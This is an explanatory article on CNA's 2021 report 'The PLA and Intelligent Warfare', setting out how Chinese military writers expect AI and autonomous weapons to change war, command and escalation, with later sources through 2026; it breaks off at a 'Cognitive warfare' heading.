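# "The PLA and Intelligent Warfare": CNA's 2021 report on how Chinese military writers expect AI to change war

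## The report, its sources and the future war they describe

"Intelligent warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*, also translated "intelligentized warfare") is the Chinese military's name for war in which artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons dominate the battlefield. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and includes all the services. Its officers and researchers have debated in print for years what such a war would look like. In October 2021 CNA, a US nonprofit research organization, published *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), which reviews 52 Chinese articles and describes what the writers agreed and disagreed on.

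CNA is the organization's full name, not an acronym, although it runs the Center for Naval Analyses, the US Department of the Navy's only federally funded research center. The center's work informs Navy, Marine Corps and Defense Department leaders. They have a direct interest in how Chinese military writers expect AI to change war because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*, Chinese military strategy focuses largely on a possible conflict over Taiwan involving the United States.

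Kevin Pollpeter trained as a Chinese linguist and studies China's space program and information warfare, according to *Kevin Pollpeter Bio* (2023) from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. Amanda Kerrigan was a research scientist in CNA's China division when the report came out. She now studies China's approach to artificial general intelligence at RAND, another US research organization. Andrew Ilachinski contributed to the 46-page report, which is subtitled "A Preliminary Analysis".

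### Xi's goal, 2017 to 2026

The survey starts on 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Pollpeter and Kerrigan wanted to see how Chinese writers discussed the subject after Xi had endorsed it at a congress, which the Party holds only once every five years. Military intelligentization covers every military use of AI, while intelligent warfare usually means the fighting itself, though the Chinese writers do not strictly distinguish the two terms.

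Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* recounts that the PLA took up mechanization in the 1950s and added informatization, the spread of information technology through the force, at the end of the twentieth century. The new guidelines added intelligentization to these two programs and declared mechanization "basically accomplished". China's defense ministry said the same about mechanization in November 2020 and also claimed significant progress in informatization.

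The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* judged the military part of Xi's report to the next congress, in 2022, to be more of a stocktake of past reforms than a plan. On 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, Xi called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further work on the military's information network, in order "to gradually establish an intelligent military system", as Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) translated it. Unlike the 2017 instruction to go faster, this statement names something to build, and "gradually" implies that the PLA has not finished building it. Xi set no date for the system, though he held the PLA to its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding. The 2017 and 2026 statements are evidence of what the leadership wants, not of what the PLA can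 do.

### The sample

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for two terms, "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", in articles that Chinese outlets published between 18 October 2017 and 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles and coded them by theme and topic. Of these, 69% came from PLA Daily, 9% from Study Times, 8% from China Social Science News, 6% from China National Defense News, and 4% each from China Youth Daily and Science & Technology Daily.

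About 36 of the articles came from PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper. China National Defense News belongs to the political department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Together the two newspapers make up 75% of the sample, so it is mostly military writing for a military audience. Over a quarter of the articles had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's top institute for military science research.

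The coding lets Pollpeter and Kerrigan report exactly how many articles raised certain themes. For many others they write only "some writers" or "several writers", and a reader who wants a number has to count footnotes. Some footnotes cite works outside the sample, including two published in the journal *China Military Science* in 2014 and 2017. One footnote, surely by mistake, attributes a claim about control over autonomous weapons to a 1998 book chapter on Chinese emigrants.

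Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge the limits of newspaper articles as evidence. The ideas in them may not represent official policy, though they may reveal which issues the wider Chinese military community is considering. Because these outlets are not research publications, the opinions may not match technological reality. The articles contain little technical discussion, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that their survey may not reflect the AI that the PLA is developing or using.

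### From machines to networks to AI

Most of the writers never define intelligent warfare, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no consensus on a definition. One of the few attempts, by Xu Jinhua, Huang Heqing and Yuan Yi in 2019, amounts to the extensive use of AI throughout the building of a military to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". The writers instead place intelligent warfare in a sequence.

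The sequence begins with mechanized warfare, in which machines replaced human strength. For much of the twentieth century, success depended on how far and how readily platforms (tanks, ships and aircraft) could move, and how much their ammunition could destroy. The shift to informatized warfare began in the 1990s. Its focus is the network that joins the platforms into a "system-of-systems", and a side wins by collecting information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligent warfare builds on this with an emphasis on AI and autonomy, and AI takes over some of the jobs that information systems helped people do.

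It is less clear how sharply the third stage differs from the second. In June 2019, a writer in PLA Daily argued that a new form of war has arrived once three things have changed in turn: the technology of the weapons, the organization of the forces, and the way commanders use them. The writer considered the change in technology decisive and thought the other two followed from it. War, in the writer's view, was moving into the advanced stage of informatized warfare and showing more and more intelligent features, but the new form had not yet arrived.

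Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, studied the same debate a year before CNA published its report. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020) found that several authors regarded intelligent warfare as highly evolved informatized warfare, while others had begun to treat intelligentization as a separate stage to aspire to. He also noted that after a 2002 Chinese defense white paper announced that war was developing toward informatization, military writers argued for years before a doctrine emerged. The 2019 white paper, which mentioned the first signs of intelligent warfare, seems to have started the same process again.

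Hsieh Yu-lin (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in the Taiwanese air force's journal, judged that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and testing. Hsieh described intelligent warfare as the fifth generation in the PLA's scheme, which also counts the ages of blades and of gunpowder. Wang Huaimin (2024), in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*, a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, argued that each age produces the technology that overcomes its own limits. The mechanized age produced the computer, and the informatized age produced AI. On that view, every stage both continues the previous one and breaks with it, which makes the dispute over continuity seem less important.

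From the articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan drew three core characteristics that separate intelligent from informatized warfare:

- AI and autonomous systems are so widespread and so prominent that they become its distinguishing feature.
- It combines human and machine intelligence, with AI performing functions that people used to perform.
- AI enters every part of military activity, including training, logistics, intelligence, weapons platforms, and command and control (C2), meaning the people, procedures and systems by which commanders direct forces.

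The middle one hides most of the disagreement, because the writers differ widely over how many functions a military should hand over.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

The writers are more specific about what a military needs before it can fight this way. Of the 52 articles, 31 discuss data, algorithms or computing power as foundations. Li Dapeng, in *China Youth Daily*, equated algorithms with intelligence, computing power with speed, and data with resources. Chai Shan wrote in *PLA Daily* that more complete data, stronger computing and better algorithms each raise the probability of victory.

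The articles come closest to ordinary administration when they discuss data. Some writers call it the "new oil". AMS authors ran a weekly series on military data in PLA Daily in the autumn of 2019, beginning with an article about waking up "sleeping" management data. They wanted standardized and centralized databases, common formats, open standards, and collections designed for military applications. These requests suggest that the PLA's data was in poor order at the time, at least in the eyes of its own researchers.

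Some writers make bolder claims about algorithms. They expect war to become a contest in which the side with better algorithms predicts the battlefield situation faster and more accurately, and may even win without fighting. Data and algorithms both depend on computing power, since neither complete data nor a good algorithm helps a commander if the answer comes late. Several writers look to quantum, photonic and biological computers for the necessary capacity. CNA's warning about technological reality applies to this passage more than to most, because in 2019 and 2020 these machines were a long way from military service.

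### The expected battlefield

If AI takes over functions from people, fewer people need to be near the fighting. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that the writers uniformly expect unmanned systems to become the main combat force. Lu Zhisheng, in PLA Daily in 2018, described systems that detect targets automatically and launch operations on their own according to the target's location, size and state. Iida (2020) found much the same in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a separate study of PLA texts for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. It describes a battle with unmanned systems at its center, while people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. However, only about a fifth of CNA's 52 articles discuss the future battlefield at all, so the agreement is among a fairly small group.

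Uncrewed machines can also go where people cannot easily live. Chong Zhiqiang imagined an autonomous system moving secretly through deep space or the deep sea and staying near a key target or chokepoint. CNA's executive summary adds the polar regions, but the report's chapters cite no one on them. Other writers extend the battlespace to the internet and the enemy's will. As examples of suitable hardware, Li Minghai named three American vehicles, the X-37B space plane and the hypersonic X-51A and HTV-2.

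Pollpeter and Kerrigan list four types of unmanned operation:

- An intrusive lone wolf operation uses a single unmanned system that acts independently. The writers hardly develop the idea.
- In a Trojan horse operation, unmanned systems move covertly to a preset position and achieve surprise from there.
- A swarm operation coordinates a large number of low-cost unmanned platforms.
- In a mothership swarm operation, a larger platform transports and commands smaller ones, in manned and unmanned combinations, for a saturation attack, which sends more attackers at once than the defense can handle.

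The footnotes cite one article for each type, and only three articles in all, so this list should not be read as PLA doctrine. PLA writers had evidently not settled on a common vocabulary, since Dahm reported a different set of four from a January 2020 PLA article. Two of those, swarm attrition and "dormant assault", in which machines lie in wait until someone activates them, resemble CNA's swarm and Trojan horse types. The other two, long-range mobile warfare across domains and a contest over cognition, are not on CNA's list.

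The writers discuss swarms more than any other type. Lu expected them to turn an advantage in quantity into one in quality. Liang Tao went further in *Study Times* in 2018, predicting "wars of attrition of swarms". He described swarms that organize themselves, scout at close range, jam, deceive, attack from many directions, and are hard to destroy. Thousands of cheap machines can exhaust a defense made of expensive ones at little cost to the attacker.

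Li Minghai, by contrast, forecasts that if AI makes combat more effective, smaller units can achieve larger effects, and a military will need fewer of them to do what it did in earlier wars. These units would operate globally and across several domains, as groups of machines or of machines and people together. This forecast is consistent with the lone wolf, for which Li is also the source. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report both forecasts without choosing between them, and their own text contains the same conflict. Their chapter opens by stating that removing people will reduce both the size of platforms and the number a mission needs, but the next page describes swarms of thousands.

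Both forecasts rest on the belief that AI gives a military more for its money, but they differ on how. If AI mainly makes machines cheap, a military can buy many and accept losses. If it mainly makes each machine better, a military can do with few. Some of the conflict may be a matter of wording, since one small unit could command a very large swarm, giving fewer units but more machines. Even so, a very large swarm would contradict the claim that there will be fewer platforms. Dahm argues that the PLA wants to paralyze an enemy's system-of-systems by striking its key elements, and that large-scale attrition may be unnecessary if this works. This is a further reason to doubt that attrition is the main aim. Trials or cost figures would settle the question, but CNA's account of the two forecasts contains neither.

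### Three stages within intelligent warfare

On 12 November 2026, PLA Daily published a newer account of the path by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, available on China Military Online as *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Grasping how combat systems evolve toward intelligence"). The older scheme puts whole eras of war in order, while Sheng, Liang and Song divide the transition to the last of those eras into three stages. In each of the first two stages, an internal conflict pushes the system into the next. The third is a continuing balance between autonomy and control.

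At first a military adds AI to its existing forces as an "enhancer". This improves parts of the force but leaves its overall structure unchanged. During this period, the military collects operating data, tests the technology and builds trust between people and machines. Eventually it needs better performance than that structure, which was not designed for AI, can deliver.

Reorganization follows once the use of AI passes a critical scale and becomes necessary rather than optional. The military changes its command structure and how it makes decisions and groups its forces. The organization becomes flatter, units combine several domains, and some functions become autonomous. In the last stage, the combat system perceives, decides, coordinates and improves itself. Sheng, Liang and Song insist that this does not simply mean "unmanned", and that more autonomy requires more human rules and supervision.

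The scheme is rather demanding when judged by the PLA Daily test of 2019, which required a change in organization as well as in technology. Organization changes only in the second of the new stages, so a military could put AI into every headquarters and weapon it owns and still, by the 2019 standard, be fighting an informatized war. The third characteristic in the CNA sample, AI in every part of military activity, would not be enough by itself.

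Much else is unchanged. The 2026 authors name data, computing power and algorithms as the technical drivers of the whole process, though they now describe them in more practical terms. Data from combat, training, exercises and tests becomes useful once people label, clean and merge it. Algorithms, they write, already approach or exceed human performance in tasks such as image recognition, route planning and drafting plans. They also discuss swarms again, but now as a problem. They argue that swarms are so unpredictable that a force built around advance planning struggles to cope with them and needs better AI of its own.

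The largest addition by Sheng, Liang and Song is their argument that no advantage in algorithms or data lasts. Most of the writers in the CNA survey treated such an advantage as something a side already has when a war starts. Sheng, Liang and Song argue that a force should keep updating its algorithms from new data, "offline" in peacetime and "online" during the fighting, and that the longer a war goes on, the more it favors the side that adapts faster. They put no dates on their three stages and do not place the PLA in any of them.

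## Whether humans or machines will command

A military that gives more of its work to AI must decide how much decision-making to hand over as well. Pollpeter and Kerrigan find that most of the Chinese writers expect people to stay in command, while a minority expect machines to take over.

### The case for human command

The majority's simplest argument, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan report it, is that humans design and produce the machines. People choose an algorithm's goals and data, so a weapon reflects human judgment before it is ever used. This is true, but it doesn't show that humans will command in battle. A programmer who shaped a weapon's behavior two years earlier is not commanding it when it fights, and a general who wanted to leave the whole fight to software could accept the argument in full.

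Two other arguments address more directly who should make decisions during the fighting. The writers describe war as a contest of wills between people. A side usually loses when its leaders or soldiers no longer want to keep fighting, and judging how close the enemy is to that point requires some understanding of fear, pride and political purpose. They also argue that machines lack creativity. Commanders often win by doing what the enemy does not expect, and a machine that has learned from past battles may be of little help when the next one is different.

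Some add that humans are best at finding a machine's weak points. If so, the spread of autonomous weapons is a reason to keep people in command, because the more an enemy relies on machines, the more a human commander gains by spotting and exploiting patterns in their behavior.

The majority view also matches Party doctrine. Marxist theory, as the Party teaches it, treats people as the decisive factor in war, and Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that weapons are important but people decide the outcome. The view is therefore well established in the PLA, but this also makes the size of the majority harder to interpret. According to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article from January 2025, editors review the newspaper's contents for alignment with military and Party positions. An officer who thought machines would decide wars might well find it easier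 to publish an article that left people in charge.

Human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share a task, appears in 34 of the 52 articles, more than mention data, algorithms or computing power. A writer who mentions teaming doesn't necessarily agree with the majority, because the term doesn't specify whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the English version of the Japanese study, found that PLA writers expect joint decision-making to become the norm, with AI and human officers making up for each other's weaknesses. Writers from either camp could agree with this account, although it gives AI a part in command, which is more than a staff assistant has.

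### The case for machine command

The minority argues mainly from speed, expecting battle to become too fast for the human brain and AI to complete the OODA loop faster than people can. Military writers often use this loop, devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd, to describe decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed.

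This argument depends on speed, not on machines having better judgment than people. A commander who approves every action adds a delay each time, and an enemy without that delay can act several times before the approval arrives. A military might therefore give up human control reluctantly, because it expects to lose otherwise.

A PLA Daily (2021) article, published after CNA's sample ended, put the length of the cycle at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War and ten minutes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2020, in the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The article concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience look slow by comparison. But the figures seem to describe how long it takes to find and hit a target, and planning an invasion takes much longer. They are therefore a good argument for automating strikes, but a much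 weaker one for automating the command of a whole campaign.

The minority supports its larger claim by citing AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, PLA thinkers saw AlphaGo's victories as a turning point because they suggested that AI could handle analysis and strategy as complex as war demands. Some of these thinkers anticipate a battlefield "singularity", after which people can no longer keep up and keeping a human in the loop becomes a liability.

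AlphaGo is also the minority's best evidence that machines can be creative. In its second game against Lee, it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and the move helped it win. But Go has fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full and an agreed way of counting the score. A commander usually has none of these, so AlphaGo's inventiveness in a well-defined contest doesn't settle whether a machine can decide what a war is for.

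In the most extreme version of this view, machines make the decisions and humans support them. A February article in PLA Daily (2020) comes close to this in its wording. It contrasts informatized war, which has "humans in the loop", with intelligent war, which has "data in the loop", and calls for people to move into an assisting role. However, the tasks it names are cleaning data, searching for information and recognizing patterns, and an officer could hand over all three and still decide every attack.

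In May 2020 another PLA Daily (2020) article shared the minority's forecast that machines will take over, but treated it as a danger. It warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactical planning up to strategic decisions, and that a misjudgment by an automated system at the strategic level could be catastrophic.

### A scale of control

Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe several degrees of human control that fall between the two camps. At the strictest, humans control the weapon at every step. In the middle, humans assign targets and missions, and the machines work out the rest. At the loosest, humans set only the goals, the software and the data.

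To see the differences, suppose a commander wants to open a safe route for aircraft, but a mobile air-defense radar is in the way.

| Decision | Humans control every step | Humans assign targets and missions | Humans set goals, software and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the air route | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Attack this radar and not another target | Commander | Commander | Machine |
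| Choose the weapon, path and time | Staff, perhaps with advice from AI | Machine | Machine |
| Confirm the target and fire | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| Continue if the radar parks beside a hospital | Operator | Machine, within the limits of its orders | Machine, within the limits of its software |
| Strike again if the first attack fails | Commander | Machine, if the mission allows it | Machine |

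A human makes the first decision in every column, so all three arrangements fit the statement that people command. The hospital example shows how much that statement can leave out. Under strict control, an operator sees the new situation and can refuse to fire. In the middle case, someone would have had to foresee the problem when writing the mission's orders. Under the loosest control, someone would have had to foresee it when designing the software, perhaps years earlier and without any particular radar in mind.

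The common terms for control describe what people do while the machine is operating, whereas the scale mostly describes what they decide beforehand. A human "in the loop" approves each action, a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" plays no part in the decision. A machine that received only a goal could still have a supervisor with a stop button, though if people are as slow as the minority argues, the supervisor might not press it in time.

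The strictest view, that humans must control every step, rests on note 48. That note mistakenly cites a chapter by Wang Gungwu on Chinese emigrants, and the same error appears in note 32 and the reference list. Pollpeter and Kerrigan may have meant Wang Ronghui, but that is a guess based on the shared surname. Readers therefore cannot check whether the writer saw such control as a lasting principle or thought it necessary only for the weapons of the time.

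### How separate the camps are

The notes raise a larger doubt about the division between majority and minority views. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same article by He Lei for the majority view in note 25 and for the minority view in note 45. They do the same with Li Minghai in notes 27 and 44, and with Chai Shan in notes 27 and 43. Dong Jianmin and Lu Zhisheng also appear on both sides, although one of the references to Lu is only a "see also". The report cites only two writers for the minority view but not the majority view.

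Careless citation could explain one or two of these cases, but it is unlikely to explain five. The writers more likely hold views that include both positions.

One way to reconcile them is to separate the levels of war. Chinese military theory distinguishes strategy, campaigns and tactics, and a writer can give tactics to machines while keeping strategy for people. This matches Iida's account of people commanding from the rear, and it would suit Li Minghai in particular. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, identify Li as a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defense University who introduced the term "algorithm game" to military writing. They connect the idea to "war control", which includes managing how a conflict escalates. Someone interested in war control could consistently want people to decide how far a war escalates while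 algorithms fight the battle.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the AlphaGo argument is about strategic decisions. Different time horizons may explain some of the rest. A writer can believe both that people must command given the AI of 2020 and that they will lose this role once machines improve. Only the doctrinal argument cannot be limited to present AI in this way. If people always decide wars, even better machines cannot take over command, unless designing the machines counts as deciding.

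In the notes, the minority view comes mostly from writers who also expressed the majority view, though the notes do not show which explanation fits which writer. It is therefore safer to treat the two views as arguments that many of the same writers found persuasive, and to be wary of any claim that a faction in the PLA wants to hand command to machines.

### Killing, liability and international rules

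Eleven of the 52 articles discuss ethics. One worry is that autonomous weapons will kill indiscriminately, and another is that people who kill through machines will become numb to killing. Such numbness could weaken the obvious safeguard against indiscriminate killing, which is to have a person approve each attack. An operator who has approved hundreds of strikes on a screen may stop looking closely at them, and would then have little control over them.

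Another question is who should be held responsible for a wrongful death. Chen Cong proposed a three-way scheme of liability, but any such scheme becomes harder to apply as human control loosens. If the radar strike hits the hospital under strict control, an operator approved it. Under loose control, the fault could lie with the commander's goal, the developers' software or the data that trained it, and each party could plausibly blame the others. Sheng, Liang and Song argued in PLA Daily in November 2026 that it will be hard to assign responsibility when an AI system behaves abnormally, because even developers cannot fully follow how it reaches its decisions.

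Some of the writers want international rules for these weapons. China's 2018 proposal to the United Nations was narrower than their concerns would suggest. It supported a ban only on fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, act without any human control during their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Chinese diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of these weapons, not their development.

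Few militaries would want a weapon that fits this description, since nobody could stop it. Even the arrangement with the least human control would fall outside the ban if a person could still stop the machine. The definition therefore allows the PLA to build nearly everything the surveyed writers imagine.

China kept the five features in a second paper in July 2022, where it called weapons of this kind "unacceptable". "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. China's commitment on nuclear weapons is firmer. In November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them.

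Other states have meanwhile moved toward wider rules. Since 2024, a UN expert group that works by consensus has been drafting elements of a possible agreement under a Dutch chair. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During a review conference in November 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument. The conference agreed only to more talks. Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, which left open whether future measures would be binding.

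China's current position is harder to establish than theirs. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported that Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, called for stronger multilateral arms control in October 2026. A government could say this while supporting either a broad ban or a very narrow one. The 2018 and 2022 papers are still better evidence of what China would accept, though its view may have changed since.

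### The argument in November 2026

In the November 2026 article, Sheng, Liang and Song put the positions that CNA divided between two camps into a single sequence. Humans begin in the loop, approving decisions level by level, and then move onto the loop, where they supervise and intervene. Eventually, they write, humans may move out of the loop, with systems that adapt by themselves. This supports the time-horizon reading of the older debate, at least for these three authors.

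Much like the minority, they think a tree-shaped command structure, in which information goes up to the center and orders come back down, is too slow for intelligent warfare. They would have people do the work of command earlier, by writing the rules of engagement, the limits of each unit's authority and the rules for coordination. Large numbers of "micro-decision centers" would then perceive, judge and act on their own within those rules. This level of human control falls somewhere between assigning missions and setting only goals and software.

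Sheng, Liang and Song nevertheless describe humans as the designers of the rules and the final arbiters. They want systems tested before they enter service, points in the decision chain where a person reviews the result, and final human control. It is hard to see how a person outside the loop could be the final arbiter of a strike that is already over. The two ideas are consistent only if arbitration means changing the rules for future strikes, or if the three writers would keep people in the loop for some decisions but not others.

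One of their safeguards works in the second way. A system passes the decision to a human when it has low confidence in its answer. This would let people concentrate on the difficult cases, but it depends on the system's confidence being low when its answer is likely to be wrong. A system that mistook an ambulance for a missile launcher with high confidence would not pass the decision to a human.

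Twelve days later PLA Daily published *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (roughly, "Understanding how intelligent warfare changes cognition"), in which Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) propose that the human brain should judge quality and the machine quantity. AI would search signals from every domain in seconds or less and might pick out an enemy commander's habits from intercepted communications. People would then be free to make strategic judgments, weigh values and think creatively.

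This sounds like the majority view of 2020, but the rest of the article reserves less for the commander. Zhang and Meng argue that the art of command need no longer depend on the flashes of insight of a few gifted people. An AI system could turn records of past wars and exercises into experience that any commander can consult. They also describe a commander who submits a first intuition to the machine and receives the opposite advice, or a plan he had never considered. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines lack creativity, and with Zhang and Meng's own decision to reserve creative thinking for people.

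Zhang and Meng welcome such disagreements because they can break a commander's habits of thought, but give no rule for whose judgment should prevail. They also advise commanders not to wait for the best possible plan, because it keeps changing during a fight, but to choose the most adaptable option according to the odds at that moment. If the machine both drafts the options and calculates the odds, a hurried commander may have little basis for overruling it.

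## Whether AI makes war faster, likelier and more fragile

The writers in the sample expect AI to speed up the fighting and so create much of the time pressure on future commanders. Some think faster fighting will reward the side that strikes first, and others think cheap machines will make wars easier to start. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cover these claims in about two pages, but draw from them one of the report's gravest warnings, that the PLA may seek to strike first.

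### From speed to surprise

Several writers expect intelligent warfare to speed up the whole OODA loop, whereas informatized warfare mainly sped up the movement of information. Sensors in several domains would organize themselves and give earlier warning, algorithms would turn their data into usable intelligence, and AI would take over part of the decision. Decisions that now take seconds would take milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

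The nanoseconds are hard to take seriously. A radio signal travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a report from a drone 30 kilometers away takes about 100,000 nanoseconds to arrive. AI also doesn't make weapons fly faster. A cruise missile moving at 900 kilometers an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometers, so saving a second on the decision to launch it hardly matters. AI can save much more time on work that takes people minutes or hours, such as sorting images or agreeing on a list of targets.

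Placing weapons near their targets in advance, as in the Trojan horse operations, would also shorten their flight. Wang Ronghui argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons suit such ambushes because they are stealthy and can spread over a wide area.

However, faster sensing also helps the defender by giving earlier warning, so speed favors surprise only if AI improves hiding more than finding. The writers, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan report them, don't compare the two. Pre-placed weapons add another risk, because a navy that finds an armed foreign drone lying off its main port may conclude that war has already begun. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, a later CNA study (Kaufman and Waidelich 2023), quotes a Chinese author who worried about this kind of ambiguity and placed attacks by AI and unmanned platforms in a "gray area" where it is hard to say whether they amount to armed conflict.

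### From surprise to the first strike

Chong Zhiqiang called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" in warfare and expected intelligent warfare to strengthen it. Surprise helps an attacker at the start, but striking first makes sense only if the attack leaves the enemy unable to hit back hard, or if waiting would be worse.

Kaufman and Waidelich studied about four dozen Chinese publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and some of the writers fill this gap for nuclear weapons. They write that a strong side may attack because it no longer fears retaliation, and a weak side because it would otherwise lose its weapons. One gives the example of antisubmarine warfare, which creates a "use it or lose it" incentive for a country that keeps missiles on submarines. AI plays only a small part in this literature. A handful of the writers list it as a new domain alongside space and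 cyberspace, and many of those describe it mainly as an aid to cyber warfare.

Experts in China also disagree about whether autonomous weapons could deliver such a disarming blow. In a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organization, Alex Lewis Richter described Chinese experts who doubt it. They point out that drones with conventional explosives are ineffective against reinforced missile silos, and that mobile launchers can hide in mountains and submarines in oceans.

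The evidence for the first-strike claim is thin. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite four articles for it (notes 88 to 92), but two could just as well describe a war already under way. One is Wang's article on ambushes. In the other, Li Minghai wrote that unmanned systems' ability to switch between combat roles makes operations more "daring and risky". Only Chong's article and one by Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang directly support the claim, and Zhao and Zhang may well have meant it as a warning, since they were reviewing the ethics of intelligent warfare.

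Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer from these articles that the PLA "may seek to strike first using autonomous systems". This wording, from their final chapter, could also mean starting a war. Their executive summary refers more narrowly to a first-mover advantage against the United States "during an armed conflict", which any military would want once a war had started.

"The PLA and Intelligent Warfare" adds that the PLA's strategy of "active defense" could encourage first strikes, since its strong offensive component includes them and possibly preemption. It cites the US Defense Department's 2020 report on the Chinese military for this. China describes active defense as defensive in strategy and offensive in operations, which allows an early attack if its leaders decide that an enemy has already begun a war. The strategy makes the inference more plausible, but it is much older than the PLA's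 interest in AI and would tempt the PLA to strike first in the same way even without autonomous weapons. Neither the strategy nor the four articles show that the PLA has planned such a strike.

### Cheap robots and the decision to fight

Some writers think AI will make war more likely even if nobody gains by striking first. Fighting with robots takes fewer lives and less money, so a government has less reason to avoid it. Cheap and effective machines may also let a weak country "even the odds" against a strong one, and they give terrorist groups more ways to attack.

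AI that lets a weak country suddenly hurt a stronger neighbor could make war more or less likely. The weak country might attack, but the neighbor also has a new reason to leave it alone. Pollpeter and Kerrigan suggest that Chinese military writers may see AI as a means of defeating the United States, and may also recognize that autonomous weapons could help weaker militaries defend themselves against China. The claim about losses has a similar problem, because robots save the lives of the soldiers they replace but don't protect a country's ports and factories from the enemy's robots.

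The dissenters argue that states will take measures to limit war because it would be so destructive. They compare the destructive power of AI-enabled weapons to that of nuclear war. They also expect AI and the Internet of Things, the network that links everyday devices, to connect societies so closely that a war would have far greater effects.

Zhao and Zhang's article is again one of the two cited for this dissent. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite it on first strikes, the lower cost of war, and the gains of weak countries or terrorists. As in the dispute over human command, the apparent disagreement between writers comes partly from one article that sets out several considerations.

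The two views are compatible, since cheap robots could make small wars easier to start while the fear of a ruinous war prevents large ones. Nuclear strategists call a similar idea the stability-instability paradox, in which rivals who are sure that neither will risk a nuclear war feel freer to fight below that level. But the comparison with nuclear weapons probably makes restraint look too easy. Leaders know roughly what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but nobody knows how far the damage from an attack on a closely connected society would spread, and a government that underestimates that damage has little reason to hold back.

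### Three weaknesses

The writers also admit that relying on AI could make a military vulnerable. AI depends on electricity, information networks and command centers, and an enemy can attack any of these with explosives, cyberattacks or electronic weapons, including an electromagnetic pulse.

AI may also be unable to handle corrupted data. Luo Fengqi argued in PLA Daily that deep-learning systems have inherent defects in interpretability and credibility that leave them "extremely vulnerable to attacks". They make mistakes recognizing voices and images, so a disguise may fool them. Luo and Wang Chunfu also considered AI inflexible because a system that solves problems only within a set range may respond badly to a new weapon or tactic.

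Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite only three articles in this passage, and they cite Luo's for all three weaknesses. They date Luo's article 27 December 2020, which would put it after their sample ends, but their link shows 27 February.

Other studies show that these worries were common. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. The writers complain that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and has no recent combat data, because China has not fought a war in over four decades. Data from exercises is a poor substitute, since exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. The writers also worry about adversarial samples, inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err.

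In their PLA Daily article of November 2026, Sheng, Liang and Song describe how such failures could spread. If an enemy poisons the data or disables one node, the system's automatic decisions can pass the error on quickly until the whole force collapses. They recommend a mesh of distributed units instead of a linear structure, functions that can move between platforms, and monitoring software that isolates faults. A mesh protects well against the loss of a command center but less well against poisoned data, because units running the same corrupted model will all make the same mistake unless the monitoring software catches it in time.

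The weaknesses affect the case for striking first in different ways. Dependence on networks strengthens it, because if both sides would be nearly blind without their command centers, each gains a great deal by hitting the other's first and has reason to fear waiting. Inflexibility also strengthens it, at least for the first attack, because the attacker can rehearse and choose a time and place that suit its software, while the defender's software has to deal with something new. This advantage fades if the enemy survives and adapts.

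Bad data should make a careful government hesitate, since it cannot be sure that its information about the enemy is correct or that its weapons will find their targets. But bad data can also cause a false alarm, and a government that believes an attack is coming may strike first even if it had not planned to. On balance, these weaknesses seem to make a first strike more tempting and less likely to work, which is dangerous. The distributed forces that Sheng, Liang and Song want would reduce the temptation, because an attacker would have no single center to destroy.

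### Cognitive warfare

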